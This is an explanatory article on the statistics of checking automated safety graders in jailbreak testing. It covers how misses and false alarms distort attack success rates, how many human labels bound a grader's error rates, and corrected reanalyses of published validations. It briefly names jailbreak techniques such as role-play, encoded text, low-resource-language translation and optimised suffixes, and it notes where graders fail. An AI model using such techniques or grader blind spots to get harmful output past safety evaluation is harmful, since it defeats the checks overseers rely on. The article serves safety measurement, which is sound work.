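# Validating automated safety graders with few human labels, and correcting attack success rates for their errors

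## Graders, human labels and attack success rates

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon or a plan for defrauding someone. Testers measure how well this training works by sending the model adversarial prompts, many of them jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a refusal), and counting the responses that contain the harmful help. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that produce such a response. One test can produce tens of thousands of responses, so testers seldom read them all. Instead, they use a grader, which is an automated classifier or language model that marks each response as harmful or not. Graders are also called judges, autograders or evaluators.

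A test reports the flagged rate, the share of responses that the grader marked as harmful. Graders make mistakes that may not cancel out, so this rate can differ greatly from the true ASR, the share that people would have marked as harmful had they judged every response. To estimate the difference, testers ask people to label a small sample of the same responses. They treat each human label, a person's verdict on one response, as correct unless they have reason to doubt it.

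### From prompts to a percentage

The industry consortium MLCommons published a test of this kind, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. It used 264 plain requests for something harmful, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. The researchers sent each request to eight models, first as written and then in versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, such as role-play and encoded text. An ensemble of language models checked each response for a refusal, decoded any disguised text, then scored whether the response treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gave usable help. It turned these scores into a verdict by a fixed rule. The ensemble graded 11.08% of responses to the plain requests as violating, and 18.65% of responses to the attacks.

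Studies differ in what they count. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a common practice of counting requests instead of responses, where a request counts as a success if any of several attempts at it works. The arithmetic below assumes the simple case of one response per attack.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests, so developers also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects and count the refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests (± 0.73 points) and refused 0% of benign ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports both a safe completion rate and a measure of needless refusals.

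A harm grader detects harmful help and a refusal grader detects refusals, and the two can disagree about whether the model withheld help in the same response. Anthropic found that its model would sometimes decline the explicit request and then give related practical detail, which a refusal grader could fairly mark as a refusal and a harm grader as harmful. The same statistics apply to both graders, with the positive class defined as whatever the grader is meant to detect. In a test for over-refusal, the positive class is the refusal of a harmless request, and every formula below applies with the over-refusal rate in place of the ASR.

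### Four outcomes and the flagged rate

Comparing a grader's verdict with a human label on the same response gives four possible outcomes. The grader may flag a harmful response (a correct flag, or true positive) or fail to flag it (a miss, or false negative). It may flag a harmless response (a false alarm, or false positive) or let it through (a correct pass, or true negative).

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of truly harmful responses that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that it doesn't flag, and one minus specificity is the false alarm rate. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that flags by tossing a coin has a J of 0, and so does one that flags everything, because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity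 is 0.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses to attacks, the true ASR is 10%, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, so J is 0.80.

| Human label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

In this example, the grader flags 18% of responses, although only 10% are harmful. It classifies 90% of harmful responses and 90% of harmless ones correctly. But harmless responses are nine times as common, so the 10% of them that it wrongly flags are as numerous as the 90% of harmful responses that it correctly flags. Half of the flags are therefore false alarms, which makes the precision 50%.

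The same sum for any grader is:

flagged rate = sensitivity × ASR + (1 − specificity) × (1 − ASR)

The left-hand product is the harmful responses that the grader catches, and the right-hand product is the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues give this formula for jailbreak tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive it for language-model graders of any kind and rearrange it into a straight line:

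flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × ASR

In the example, the reported ASR is 10% + 0.8 × the true ASR. A model that never gave harmful help would still get a reported ASR of 10%, and each percentage point of true ASR adds only 0.8 points to the reported rate. Lee and colleagues also show that the two rates are equal when the true ASR is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). Here that is 50%, so the grader overstates any ASR below 50% and understates any above it.

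The grader overstates the attack success rate (ASR) most for the safest models. Suppose a model's true ASR is 1%. Of 10,000 responses, 100 are harmful, and the grader flags 90 of them along with 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The reported ASR is then 10.8%, and only about 8% of the flagged responses are harmful. At the same error rates, a model with a true ASR of 10% has a reported ASR of 18%, so a tenfold difference in true ASR appears as less than a twofold difference.

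Over-refusal tests often have this problem because the true rates are now so low. A refusal grader with a 10% false alarm rate could not have produced Anthropic's figure of 0%. A count of zero means the grader raised no false alarms on that set of prompts, but it may still have missed some refusals.

Precision depends on how common harmful responses are, so a figure measured on one set does not transfer to another. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six graders on 330 responses, 73 of which people had labeled as successful jailbreaks. The prompted grader from JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of responses, but its precision was 64.7%. Those figures imply about 85 flags, of which about 55 were correct. With the same error rates, precision would have been even lower on a set with a smaller share of successful jailbreaks.

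Graders in actual use differ considerably in whether they lean towards misses or false alarms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated set-up of three graders with 600 human labels and found a false alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 23.6%. Maple and colleagues instead tuned their ensemble to miss little, and measured a miss rate of 16.4% and a false alarm rate of 37.9%. Putting these error rates into the formula gives the following flagged rates.

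| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | True ASR 1% | True ASR 10% | True ASR 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 0.900 | 0.900 | 10.8% | 18.0% | 50.0% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 0.764 | 0.977 | 3.0% | 9.7% | 39.4% |
| Maple and colleagues | 0.836 | 0.621 | 38.4% | 42.5% | 60.8% |

A cautious grader like the leaderboard's gives an attack success rate close to the true one when the true rate is 10%, but underestimates it when attacks succeed often. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports such an underestimate: its grader flagged 402 of 618 responses as breaches, while a human annotator counted 494. Most of those responses were selected because the grader had found them hard.

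In the MLCommons row, the benchmark's reported flagged rate is 18.65%, but with a false alarm rate of 37.9% the flagged rate cannot drop below 37.9%, whatever the models do. The error rates came from a set of 859 human-labelled responses, built from 15 seed prompts and a partly different group of models. Unless the estimates are off by far more than chance would suggest, the same error rates cannot apply across the benchmark itself. Maple and colleagues caution that the ensemble's error may vary across attacks, hazards and models, and that readers should not take the absolute rates as precise.

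In practice, a tester has the 1,800 flags and a labelled sample, which is a small set of responses with both a verdict and a human label, but doesn't know the true ASR or the full table of 10,000. A random sample of 400 from the invented test would contain, on average, 36 correct flags, 4 misses, 36 false alarms and 324 correct passes. From these counts the tester can estimate sensitivity (36 of 40), specificity (324 of 360) and precision (36 of 72), and can use formulas based on such estimates to correct the 18% towards 10%. The counts in any one sample will vary around these averages. The sensitivity estimate is the least reliable because it rests on only 40 responses.

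### Sampling error and grader error

A reported attack success rate differs from the true one because of sampling error and grader error. Sampling error arises because a test uses only some of the prompts and responses it could have used, and it shrinks as the number of graded responses grows. Grader error comes from misses and false alarms, and grading more responses does not reduce it.

Testers usually express sampling error as a confidence interval, a range computed by a procedure designed to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, most often 95%. Coverage is the share of studies in which the interval actually contains it. For a flagged rate p on n responses, the textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 18% of 10,000 responses are flagged, the interval is about 17.2% to 18.8%.

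That range covers the flagged rate as often as it should, but it would almost never include the true ASR of 10%. A smaller test would include it more often. With 100 responses, the interval would extend about 7.5 points on either side, and it would include 10% in a little under half of repeated studies. Increasing the sample from 100 responses to 10,000 narrows the interval around the flagged rate without moving it toward the true ASR. Lee and colleagues point out that existing methods for putting error bars on model evaluations assume that the grader's labels are true, an assumption that fails here.

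Grader error also complicates comparisons over time. If a developer replaces its grader between two releases, sensitivity and specificity change, so the reported rate shifts even if the model's behaviour has not. Partly for this reason, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier system cards.

### How graders changed between 2023 and 2026

The first widely used graders for jailbreaks were lists of phrases. The 2023 study that introduced GCG, an attack that adds a machine-optimised string to the request, counted a response as a success if it contained none of a set of refusal expressions. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that phrase lists made up 23.1% of grader use, ranking second, just ahead of human annotation. It also tested phrase lists on human-labelled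 data. On one dataset the GCG list had a recall of 0.99, a precision of 0.58 and an accuracy of 0.59. These figures imply that it also flagged roughly nine in ten of the harmless responses, so its J was barely above zero.

Other researchers of that period adopted the moderation classifiers that websites use to screen for abusive content. These make the opposite error, often missing harmful responses, because dangerous instructions can be polite. In the same test by Ran and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.09. Classifiers trained for the purpose did better, notably the one released in 2024 with the HarmBench benchmark, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to recognise whether a response carries out a specified harmful behaviour.

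Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that most graders were measuring the wrong thing, because a response can avoid refusing without giving the attacker any useful information. They found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so vacuous answers are common among apparent successes. Their grader is a language model prompted with a rubric. It scores a refusal as zero and any other response as the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. To check the grader, five people labelled 1,361 responses. On average, phrase matching overstated the human scores by 0.484, and the rubric grader overstated them by 0.012.

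Prompted language models had become the mainstream method by 2026, according to *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Newer designs give the model more structure than a single question. JailMeter first extracts the parts of the response that bear on the request, while JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores each. When Mu ran the five prompted graders on the same underlying model, JADES agreed best with people on both test sets, though one of those sets came from JADES's developers. Graders that ask for one overall verdict did noticeably worse, and HarmBench's trained classifier remained competitive. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) still lists phrase matching as one of two common approaches. It shows the method scoring a plain warning about the dangers of laundry detergent as a successful jailbreak because the warning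 contains no stock refusal phrase.

The choice of grader can determine whether an attack appears to work. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and scored 150 combinations of request and model with three graders. The attack's success rate was 96.0% with a phrase list, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a prompted model using the StrongREJECT rubric. They also read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

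Prompted graders can disagree just as badly among themselves. Davis and colleagues kept the judging prompt fixed and changed only the language model, and the reported ASR of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. Their three models were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so the spread may well be narrower among the larger graders that developers use. Disagreement alone cannot show which graders are wrong, so human labels on the individual responses are still needed.

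## How many labels bound a grader's error rates

With 59 human labels, a tester can show that a grader misses fewer than 5% of harmful responses, provided that all 59 responses are harmful and the grader flagged every one. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes 299 labels. The same numbers apply to false alarms if the responses are all harmless and the grader flagged none of them. In practice, testers usually need many more labels, because most graders make mistakes and most responses in a safety test are harmless.

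### When the grader makes no errors

Suppose that a grader's true miss rate (one minus its sensitivity) is e, and that its errors on different responses are independent. The chance that it catches all of m harmful responses is then (1 − e)^m. With a miss rate of 10%, it would catch 59 out of 59 about once in 500 tries. With a miss rate of 5%, it would do so about once in 20. After a clean run, the tester can rule out every miss rate that would have produced one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left solves (1 − e)^m = 0.05, which gives

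upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

For m = 59 the bound is 4.95%, and for m = 299 it is just under 1%. The bound is approximately 3/m, which is known as the "rule of three". Drug regulators use this approximation when no one in a trial had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to harmful responses rather than grader errors. It takes 299 prompts with no harmful response to bound the rate at 1%, and 2,995 to bound it at 0.1%.

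A tester who expects the grader to make a few errors can use the same binomial reasoning to calculate how many labeled responses are needed to keep the 95% upper bound on an error rate below a limit. Only harmful responses count toward this number for the miss rate, and only harmless ones for the false alarm rate.

| Limit on the error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
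| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose a column before labelling. Someone who plans for 59 labels, sees one error and then continues to 93 gives the grader two chances to pass. A grader with a true miss rate of exactly 5% then passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

A grader's true miss rate must also be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A grader with a true miss rate of 2% would catch 59 out of 59 only 30% of the time. Using 124 labels and allowing two errors raises its chance of passing to 55%. The graders described above missed 16% and 24% on human-labelled responses, so no realistic number of labels would show that either has a miss rate below 5%. For graders like these, it is more useful to ask how precisely the labels can estimate the error rate.

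### Intervals when it makes some

In the invented example, the grader catches 36 of the 40 harmful responses in an average sample of 400, so its estimated sensitivity is 90%. The textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 80.7% to 99.3%.

That formula calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one. The Wilson interval instead tries out each possible true rate, calculates the standard error at that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed one is within 1.96 standard errors of it. For x successes in n trials, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the result is

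(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√n/(n + z²) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

For 36 out of 40, this gives 77.0% to 96.0%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 36 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true rate at which 36 or fewer would occur that often. Here it runs from 76.3% to 97.2%. Both intervals extend lower than the textbook one, which matters because a safety tester most needs to know whether sensitivity is low.

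The textbook interval is least reliable for rates near 0 or 1, and a good grader's error rates should be near 0. If the grader makes no errors on the labeled sample, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even with only 10 labels. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found single-point intervals on a real benchmark of 20 questions, along with others that extended past 0% or 100%. In their simulated evaluations, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 100 observations each, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

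Coverage can be much worse than that average. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5%, the exact coverage is 94.5% with 591 observations but 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because, at 592, the interval around a single observed event stops just short of 0.5%, so it misses the true rate in every sample with exactly one event (about 15% of samples). More data does not reliably improve coverage, and neither do the usual rules of thumb. Many textbooks allow the formula when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, but Brown and colleagues showed that coverage can then still fall to 87.5%, however large the sample.

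Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, along with a Bayesian interval that behaves much like it. They call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless coverage must never drop below the stated level. Bowyer and colleagues also favour Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The Wilson interval's coverage dips to about 84% when the true error rate is so low that the expected number of errors in the sample is about 0.18. The interval misses the true rate there because its lower limit is too high, which doesn't matter to a tester who only needs an upper limit.

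So Wilson is a sensible default for describing a grader, but Clopper–Pearson is safer for claiming that an error rate is below some limit. The zero-error rule is the one-sided version of Clopper–Pearson. The two-sided version leaves 2.5% for each tail, which raises the upper bound for 59 clean labels to 6.1%. Getting that bound below 5% takes 72 clean labels, or 73 with Wilson. A validation should therefore state which kind of bound it reports.

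### Only harmful responses count towards sensitivity

In the example, 360 of the 400 random labels fall on harmless responses. These labels provide an estimate of the false alarm rate but no information about sensitivity. With 36 false alarms in 360, the Wilson interval for the false alarm rate is 7.3% to 13.5%, a third as wide as the one for sensitivity.

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points either way, a tester needs about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 harmful responses. If one response in ten is harmful, finding that many takes about 1,380 random labels. Estimating a false alarm rate of 10% with the same precision takes only about 154. Medical researchers plan studies the same way with Buderer's formula, described in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*. They calculate the number of cases needed, then divide by the fraction of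 people who have the condition. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, sets a higher requirement of 158 cases at the same sensitivity and precision, or 1,580 people if a tenth have the deficiency.

The same scaling applies to zero-error bounds. If the true ASR is 10%, a random sample of 590 responses contains 59 harmful ones on average but will often contain fewer, so a tester who wants to be 95% sure of getting at least 59 needs to label about 720. If the true ASR is 1%, finding the required 138 harmful responses takes 13,800 random labels on average, more than the 10,000 responses in the whole test. This is the main reason to seek out likely harmful responses to label, although the estimates then have to account for how the tester chose them.

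Only defective cases can be wrongly accepted, so only they belong in the denominator of the false acceptance rate, but it is easy to include the others. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested an automated check for software agents on 271 deliberately altered cases, and the check accepted none of the 209 that were defective. An earlier version of the paper divided by all 271 and reported an upper bound of 1.4% on the false acceptance rate. An outside reviewer spotted the mistake, and the corrected bound is 1.8%.

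*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for audio-language models, makes a larger mistake. People labelled 186 of 500 responses unsafe, and the grader missed 3 of those. The paper gives the false negative rate as "only 3/500", or 0.6%, but the correct rate is 3/186, or 1.6%, with an upper Wilson limit of 4.6%. The grader still looks sensitive. Its false alarm rate is 43/314, or 13.7%.

### A validation with 270 labels

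The wrong denominator causes a bigger problem in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025). Said and Sani sent three models harmful requests in English and Hausa, phrased in different tenses, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. The grader marked 64.8% of the 1,440 responses as unsafe. Two experts then labelled 270 of the responses. The paper reports that the grader agreed with the human labels on 234 of these, with a precision of 94.4%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. The paper describes the false negative rate as missing one violation in ten.

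The paper also reports 26 misses, which is 9.6% of all 270 labelled responses. The 9.6% can't be a share of the harmful responses alone, because there would have to be about 271 of them, more than the whole sample. The other 10 disagreements must be false alarms, and 10 is 3.7% of 270. Both published rates are therefore shares of all the labelled responses.

The rest of the table follows from the reported precision and Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance). With 10 false alarms, a precision of 94.4% means there were between 167 and 170 correct flags. Only 167 gives the reported kappa of 0.692.

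| Human label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 167 | 26 | 193 |
| Harmless | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| Total | 177 | 93 | 270 |

The miss rate is 26/193, or 13.5%, with a Wilson interval of 9.4% to 19.0%. The false alarm rate is 10/77, or 13.0%, with an interval of 7.2% to 22.3%. Any of the other counts that fit the precision would also put both rates between 13.0% and 13.5%. The false alarm rate is thus more than three times the published figure, and a grader that seemed to lean heavily towards misses turns out to be about equally prone to both errors. (The paper presents the kappa as agreement between the two experts. Since this table reproduces it exactly, it probably measures agreement between the grader and the human labels.)

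Said and Sani conclude from the misses that their attack success rates are conservative lower bounds. With a miss rate of 13.5% and a false-positive rate of 13.0%, the flagged rate equals the true ASR when both are about 49%. The overall flagged rate of 64.8% is above that point, so it is likely too low. But the grader flagged 42.8% of responses to requests phrased in the future tense, and if the same error rates apply there, that figure is too high. Anyone using the published error rates would put the crossover at 28% and wrongly conclude that the 42.8% is too low.

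Other validations allow the same reconstruction. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared their grader with 200 blind labels by one author and reported 80.0% agreement, 81.1% precision and 76.0% recall. Those figures fit 73 correct flags, 17 false alarms, 23 misses and 87 correct passes. Recall was therefore estimated from 96 responses (73 + 23), and its Wilson interval runs from 67% to 83%. Reporting the four counts would make this reconstruction unnecessary.

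### Separate bounds for each harm and model

A grader can work well for fraud but badly for biology, and an overall error rate may not show the difference. Checking for such differences requires enough harmful and harmless responses in each harm category. *AI Security Leaderboard* divided its 600 human labels among five categories, with the following results (95% Wilson intervals in brackets).

| Harm | Misses | Miss rate | False alarms | False alarm rate |
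| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | 20 of 60 | 33.3% (22.7–45.9) | 0 of 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 | 19.0% (10.0–33.3) | 5 of 66 | 7.6% (3.3–16.5) |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 | 11.4% (5.0–24.0) | 0 of 92 | 0.0% (0.0–4.0) |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 | 26.9% (16.8–40.3) | 1 of 85 | 1.2% (0.2–6.4) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 | 22.9% (13.3–36.5) | 2 of 91 | 2.2% (0.6–7.7) |
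| All | 58 of 246 | 23.6% (18.7–29.3) | 8 of 354 | 2.3% (1.1–4.4) |

The grader raised no false alarms on biological or cyber responses. The data rule out a false alarm rate above 4% for cyber, but the rate for biology could be as high as 16% because only 20 biological responses were harmless. The intervals for the miss rate are 19 to 24 percentage points wide for individual harms, compared with about 11 points overall.

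Miss rates are even harder to estimate for individual models, because safer models give fewer harmful responses. People labelled 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and found none harmful, so no miss rate could be calculated. For GPT-5.5, they initially labelled five responses harmful, and the grader had missed all five, a miss rate of 100%. Reviewers then rechecked the five without seeing the earlier verdicts and reclassified them all as harmless, so GPT-5.5 has no miss rate either. *AI Security Leaderboard* argues that grader error does not affect its comparisons between models, partly because error rates were similar across them, but it has miss rates only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

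The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of groups. The leaderboard used 246 harmful responses to estimate an overall miss rate to within about 5 points. Matching that precision for each of the five harms would take roughly 1,230 harmful responses, and for each of the 20 pairings of harm and model, roughly 4,900. The MLCommons benchmark has eleven hazards and eight models, or 88 pairings. Even if the grader never made a mistake, showing that its miss rate is below 5% in each pairing would take 5,192 harmful responses. At an ASR of 10%, getting that many would take labeling about 52,000 randomly chosen responses.

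If the sample is planned around an average ASR, the groups where harmful responses are rarest will probably contain too few of them. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a medical trial with the same problem. Its planners assumed that each infection would be present in 10% of patients on average. That did not guarantee enough cases of the rarer infections, so the protocol provided for extra samples from archives and the laboratory.

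Whether many bounds need a stricter confidence level depends on the claim. A tester who claims only that every group's error rate is below 5%, and makes that claim only if every group passes, needs just 59 clean labels in each. If the claim is false, at least one group has a rate of 5% or more, and that group has at most a 5% chance of passing. A tester who publishes a separate upper bound for each of eleven hazards and wants all of them to be right together needs a stricter level, because eleven independent 95% bounds could all hold as little as 57% of the time. The zero-event formula, unlike the rule of three, works at any significance level (*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*). Replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/11 keeps the overall risk at 5% and raises the requirement from 59 clean labels per hazard to 106. For 88 pairings, the requirement is 146 each.

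These numbers hold only if the labels are independent, which they often aren't. Testers tend to generate many prompts from a few templates, and a grader that misclassifies one response may misclassify others from the same template. As a first approximation, Kaur suggests dividing the number of observations by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the average number per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With ten responses per template and a correlation of 0.1, a tester would need about 112 labels instead of 59. At the same correlation, the 859 labels in the MLCommons validation, about 57 for each seed prompt, would be equivalent to about 130 independent ones. Kaur prefers models that represent the clusters directly. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian model of that type was the only method that kept the right coverage for clustered data at every sample size. If a tester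 can label only a fixed number of responses, labelling one from each of many prompts will usually give a more precise estimate of the grader's error rates than labelling many from a few prompts.

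## The view that high agreement with humans is enough

Most researchers who check a grader against human labels label tens or hundreds of responses and report how often the grader matched the labels. They then publish the grader's flagged rate as the attack success rate, without using the labels to correct it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes this as the usual practice in AI research and in neighbouring fields such as software engineering.

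### The case for the practice

Checking a grader's agreement with humans takes few labels. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models, and two language models scored both the reasoning and the final answer for 20 kinds of harm. Three people checked the graders on 80 samples. In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on everyday conversations in which an innocent request becomes dangerous because of something earlier, such as reusing a cutting board that held raw chicken. They checked 300 of roughly 9,400 graded conversations.

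Graders also often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In the work by Li and colleagues, Cohen's kappa between a grader and a person averaged 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for final answers, compared with 0.62 and 0.68 between two people. Agreement between human annotators was 0.80 in *AI Security Leaderboard* and 0.86 on a related measure in the study by Huang and colleagues. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents a jailbreak defence, compared several candidate graders with the majority verdict of three experts on 50 responses per attack type. GPT-4o agreed most often, at 98.3%, and agreement among the experts was 99.1%. If a second person would disagree with the labels about as often as the grader does, paying people to label everything seems to gain little.

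When a grader's errors are mostly in one direction, researchers can report the flagged rate as a bound on the true rate. The grader in *SARSteer* made 43 false alarms and 3 misses, so the paper calls its attack success rates upper bounds. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found 5 false alarms and no misses. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) found 1 false alarm and 13 misses, and called their harmful response rates slight underestimates. All three papers conclude that their results are conservative, although the first two graders overcount harmful responses and the third undercounts them.

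| Source | Human-labelled sample | Agreement | Kappa | False alarms | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 80 | 85–87% (exact score, 1 to 5) | 0.71–0.74 | Not given | Not given |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 | 89.7% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 90.8% | 0.81 | 43 | 3 |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | 97 | 94.8% | 0.90 | 5 | 0 |
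| Kumar and colleagues | 200 | 93.0% | 0.86 (calculated) | 1 | 13 |
| *DoubtProbe* | 50 per attack type | 98.3% | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Official guidance has started to call for more than high agreement with humans. According to Arawjo, a 2026 working draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for confidence intervals, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks for "error mitigation" when a language model does the grading. Arawjo adds that neither recommends methods for small samples or for language-model graders.

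### What agreement leaves out

Raw agreement can be high for uninteresting reasons. If 90% of responses are harmless, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if the grader and the person gave verdicts independently, each at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

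In the invented test of 10,000 responses, the grader flags 18% and people would label 10% harmful. By chance, both would call a response harmful 0.18 × 0.10 = 1.8% of the time and harmless 0.82 × 0.90 = 73.8% of the time, so Pe is 75.6%. Observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is 0.144/0.244, or about 0.59. That is just below 0.61, where agreement becomes "substantial" on a widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Despite this level of agreement, using the grader gives an ASR of 18% when the true ASR is 10%.

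Neither statistic shows whether misses and false alarms balance. Agreement depends on their sum, but the error in the count depends on the difference between them:

flagged rate − true ASR = (false alarms − misses) / number of responses

The invented grader makes 900 false alarms and 100 misses. A grader that made 500 of each would have the same 90% agreement and a lower kappa, 0.44, but it would report the correct ASR of 10%. A tester who chose between them by kappa would pick the first grader, whose ASR is wrong.

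Comparing a grader's agreement with humans to humans' agreement with each other has the same problem. Two people who disagree at random will arrive at similar totals, but a grader that disagrees with them no more often will get the total wrong if its errors nearly always go in the same direction.

Agreement does limit how wrong the count can be. Leaving sampling error aside, the flagged rate on a random sample can't differ from the human rate by more than the share of disagreements. Deng and colleagues found 31 disagreements in 300 and don't report their direction, so the average safety rate of their 16 models, 57.4%, could be up to about 10 points too high or too low. (They also re-examined the disagreements. If they didn't recheck the matches as well, this could only have raised agreement.)

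An error of that size would not change the benchmark's broad finding, since the models' safety rates range from 2.9% to 92.7%, but it matters much more for comparing the top models. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also the grader, scored highest, 0.17 points ahead of GPT-6 Sol. That gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In addition, 300 labels across 16 models is about 19 each, far too few to show whether the grader favoured its own responses.

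The limit is even less helpful when the reported rates are low. Li and colleagues count a "leak" when the reasoning is seriously harmful but the answer isn't, and an "escape" when the reverse happens. Leaks occurred on fewer than 1% of prompts for 13 of the 15 models, and escapes were that rare for 14. Even if all 80 human-checked samples had been harmless and the graders had flagged none, a false alarm rate of up to 3.7% would remain possible, which is above the highest leak rate in the study (3.05%). False alarms must be rarer than that, because the flagged rates are so low. But the labels can't establish whether most of the few flags are correct.

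The scoring rule adds to the problem, because a text counts as seriously harmful if it scores 4 or more on any one of the 20 scales. If each scale gave a false alarm on one in a thousand harmless texts, up to 2% of harmless texts would count as seriously harmful. The 1,600 human scores are also not independent, since they cover only 80 texts.

### Balanced samples make agreement look better

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost every response belongs to one class. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that two people agreed on whether the text was coherent for 85.2% of responses, but their kappa was only 0.24 because nearly all of the text was coherent. The paper calls kappa uninformative in such a case. Harmful responses from a well-defended model can be as rare as incoherent ones, so researchers often label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses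 instead of a random sample.

Kumar and colleagues trained three open models to refuse harmful requests, using either a standard method or a new one that moves from easy training examples to hard ones, and graded the models' responses with GPT-4o-mini. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. One of the flagged responses was harmless, and 13 of the unflagged ones were harmful.

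Unflagged responses are half of this sample, but they are usually a much larger part of a test. Suppose that the grader flags 10% of all responses and makes the same errors as in the sample. Then

true rate = 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 21.6%

The true rate is more than double the reported one, despite the 93% agreement. On the full set of responses, agreement would fall to 88% and kappa would fall from 0.86 to 0.57. Sensitivity would fall even more, from 88% in the sample, where the grader caught 99 of 112 harmful responses, to 46% on the full set.

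The 95% Wilson interval for 13 in 100 runs from 7.8% to 21.0%, which puts the true rate between about 17% and 29%.

These numbers also cast doubt on the claim that the comparison between training methods is conservative. On average, the grader flagged 23.5% of responses after standard training and 9.9% after the new method, a gap of 13.6 points. If 13% of unflagged responses are harmful in both cases, the true rates are 33.2% and 21.5%, and the gap shrinks to 11.7 points. The new method would still be better, but it would remove about 35% of harmful responses rather than the 58% suggested by the flagged rates.

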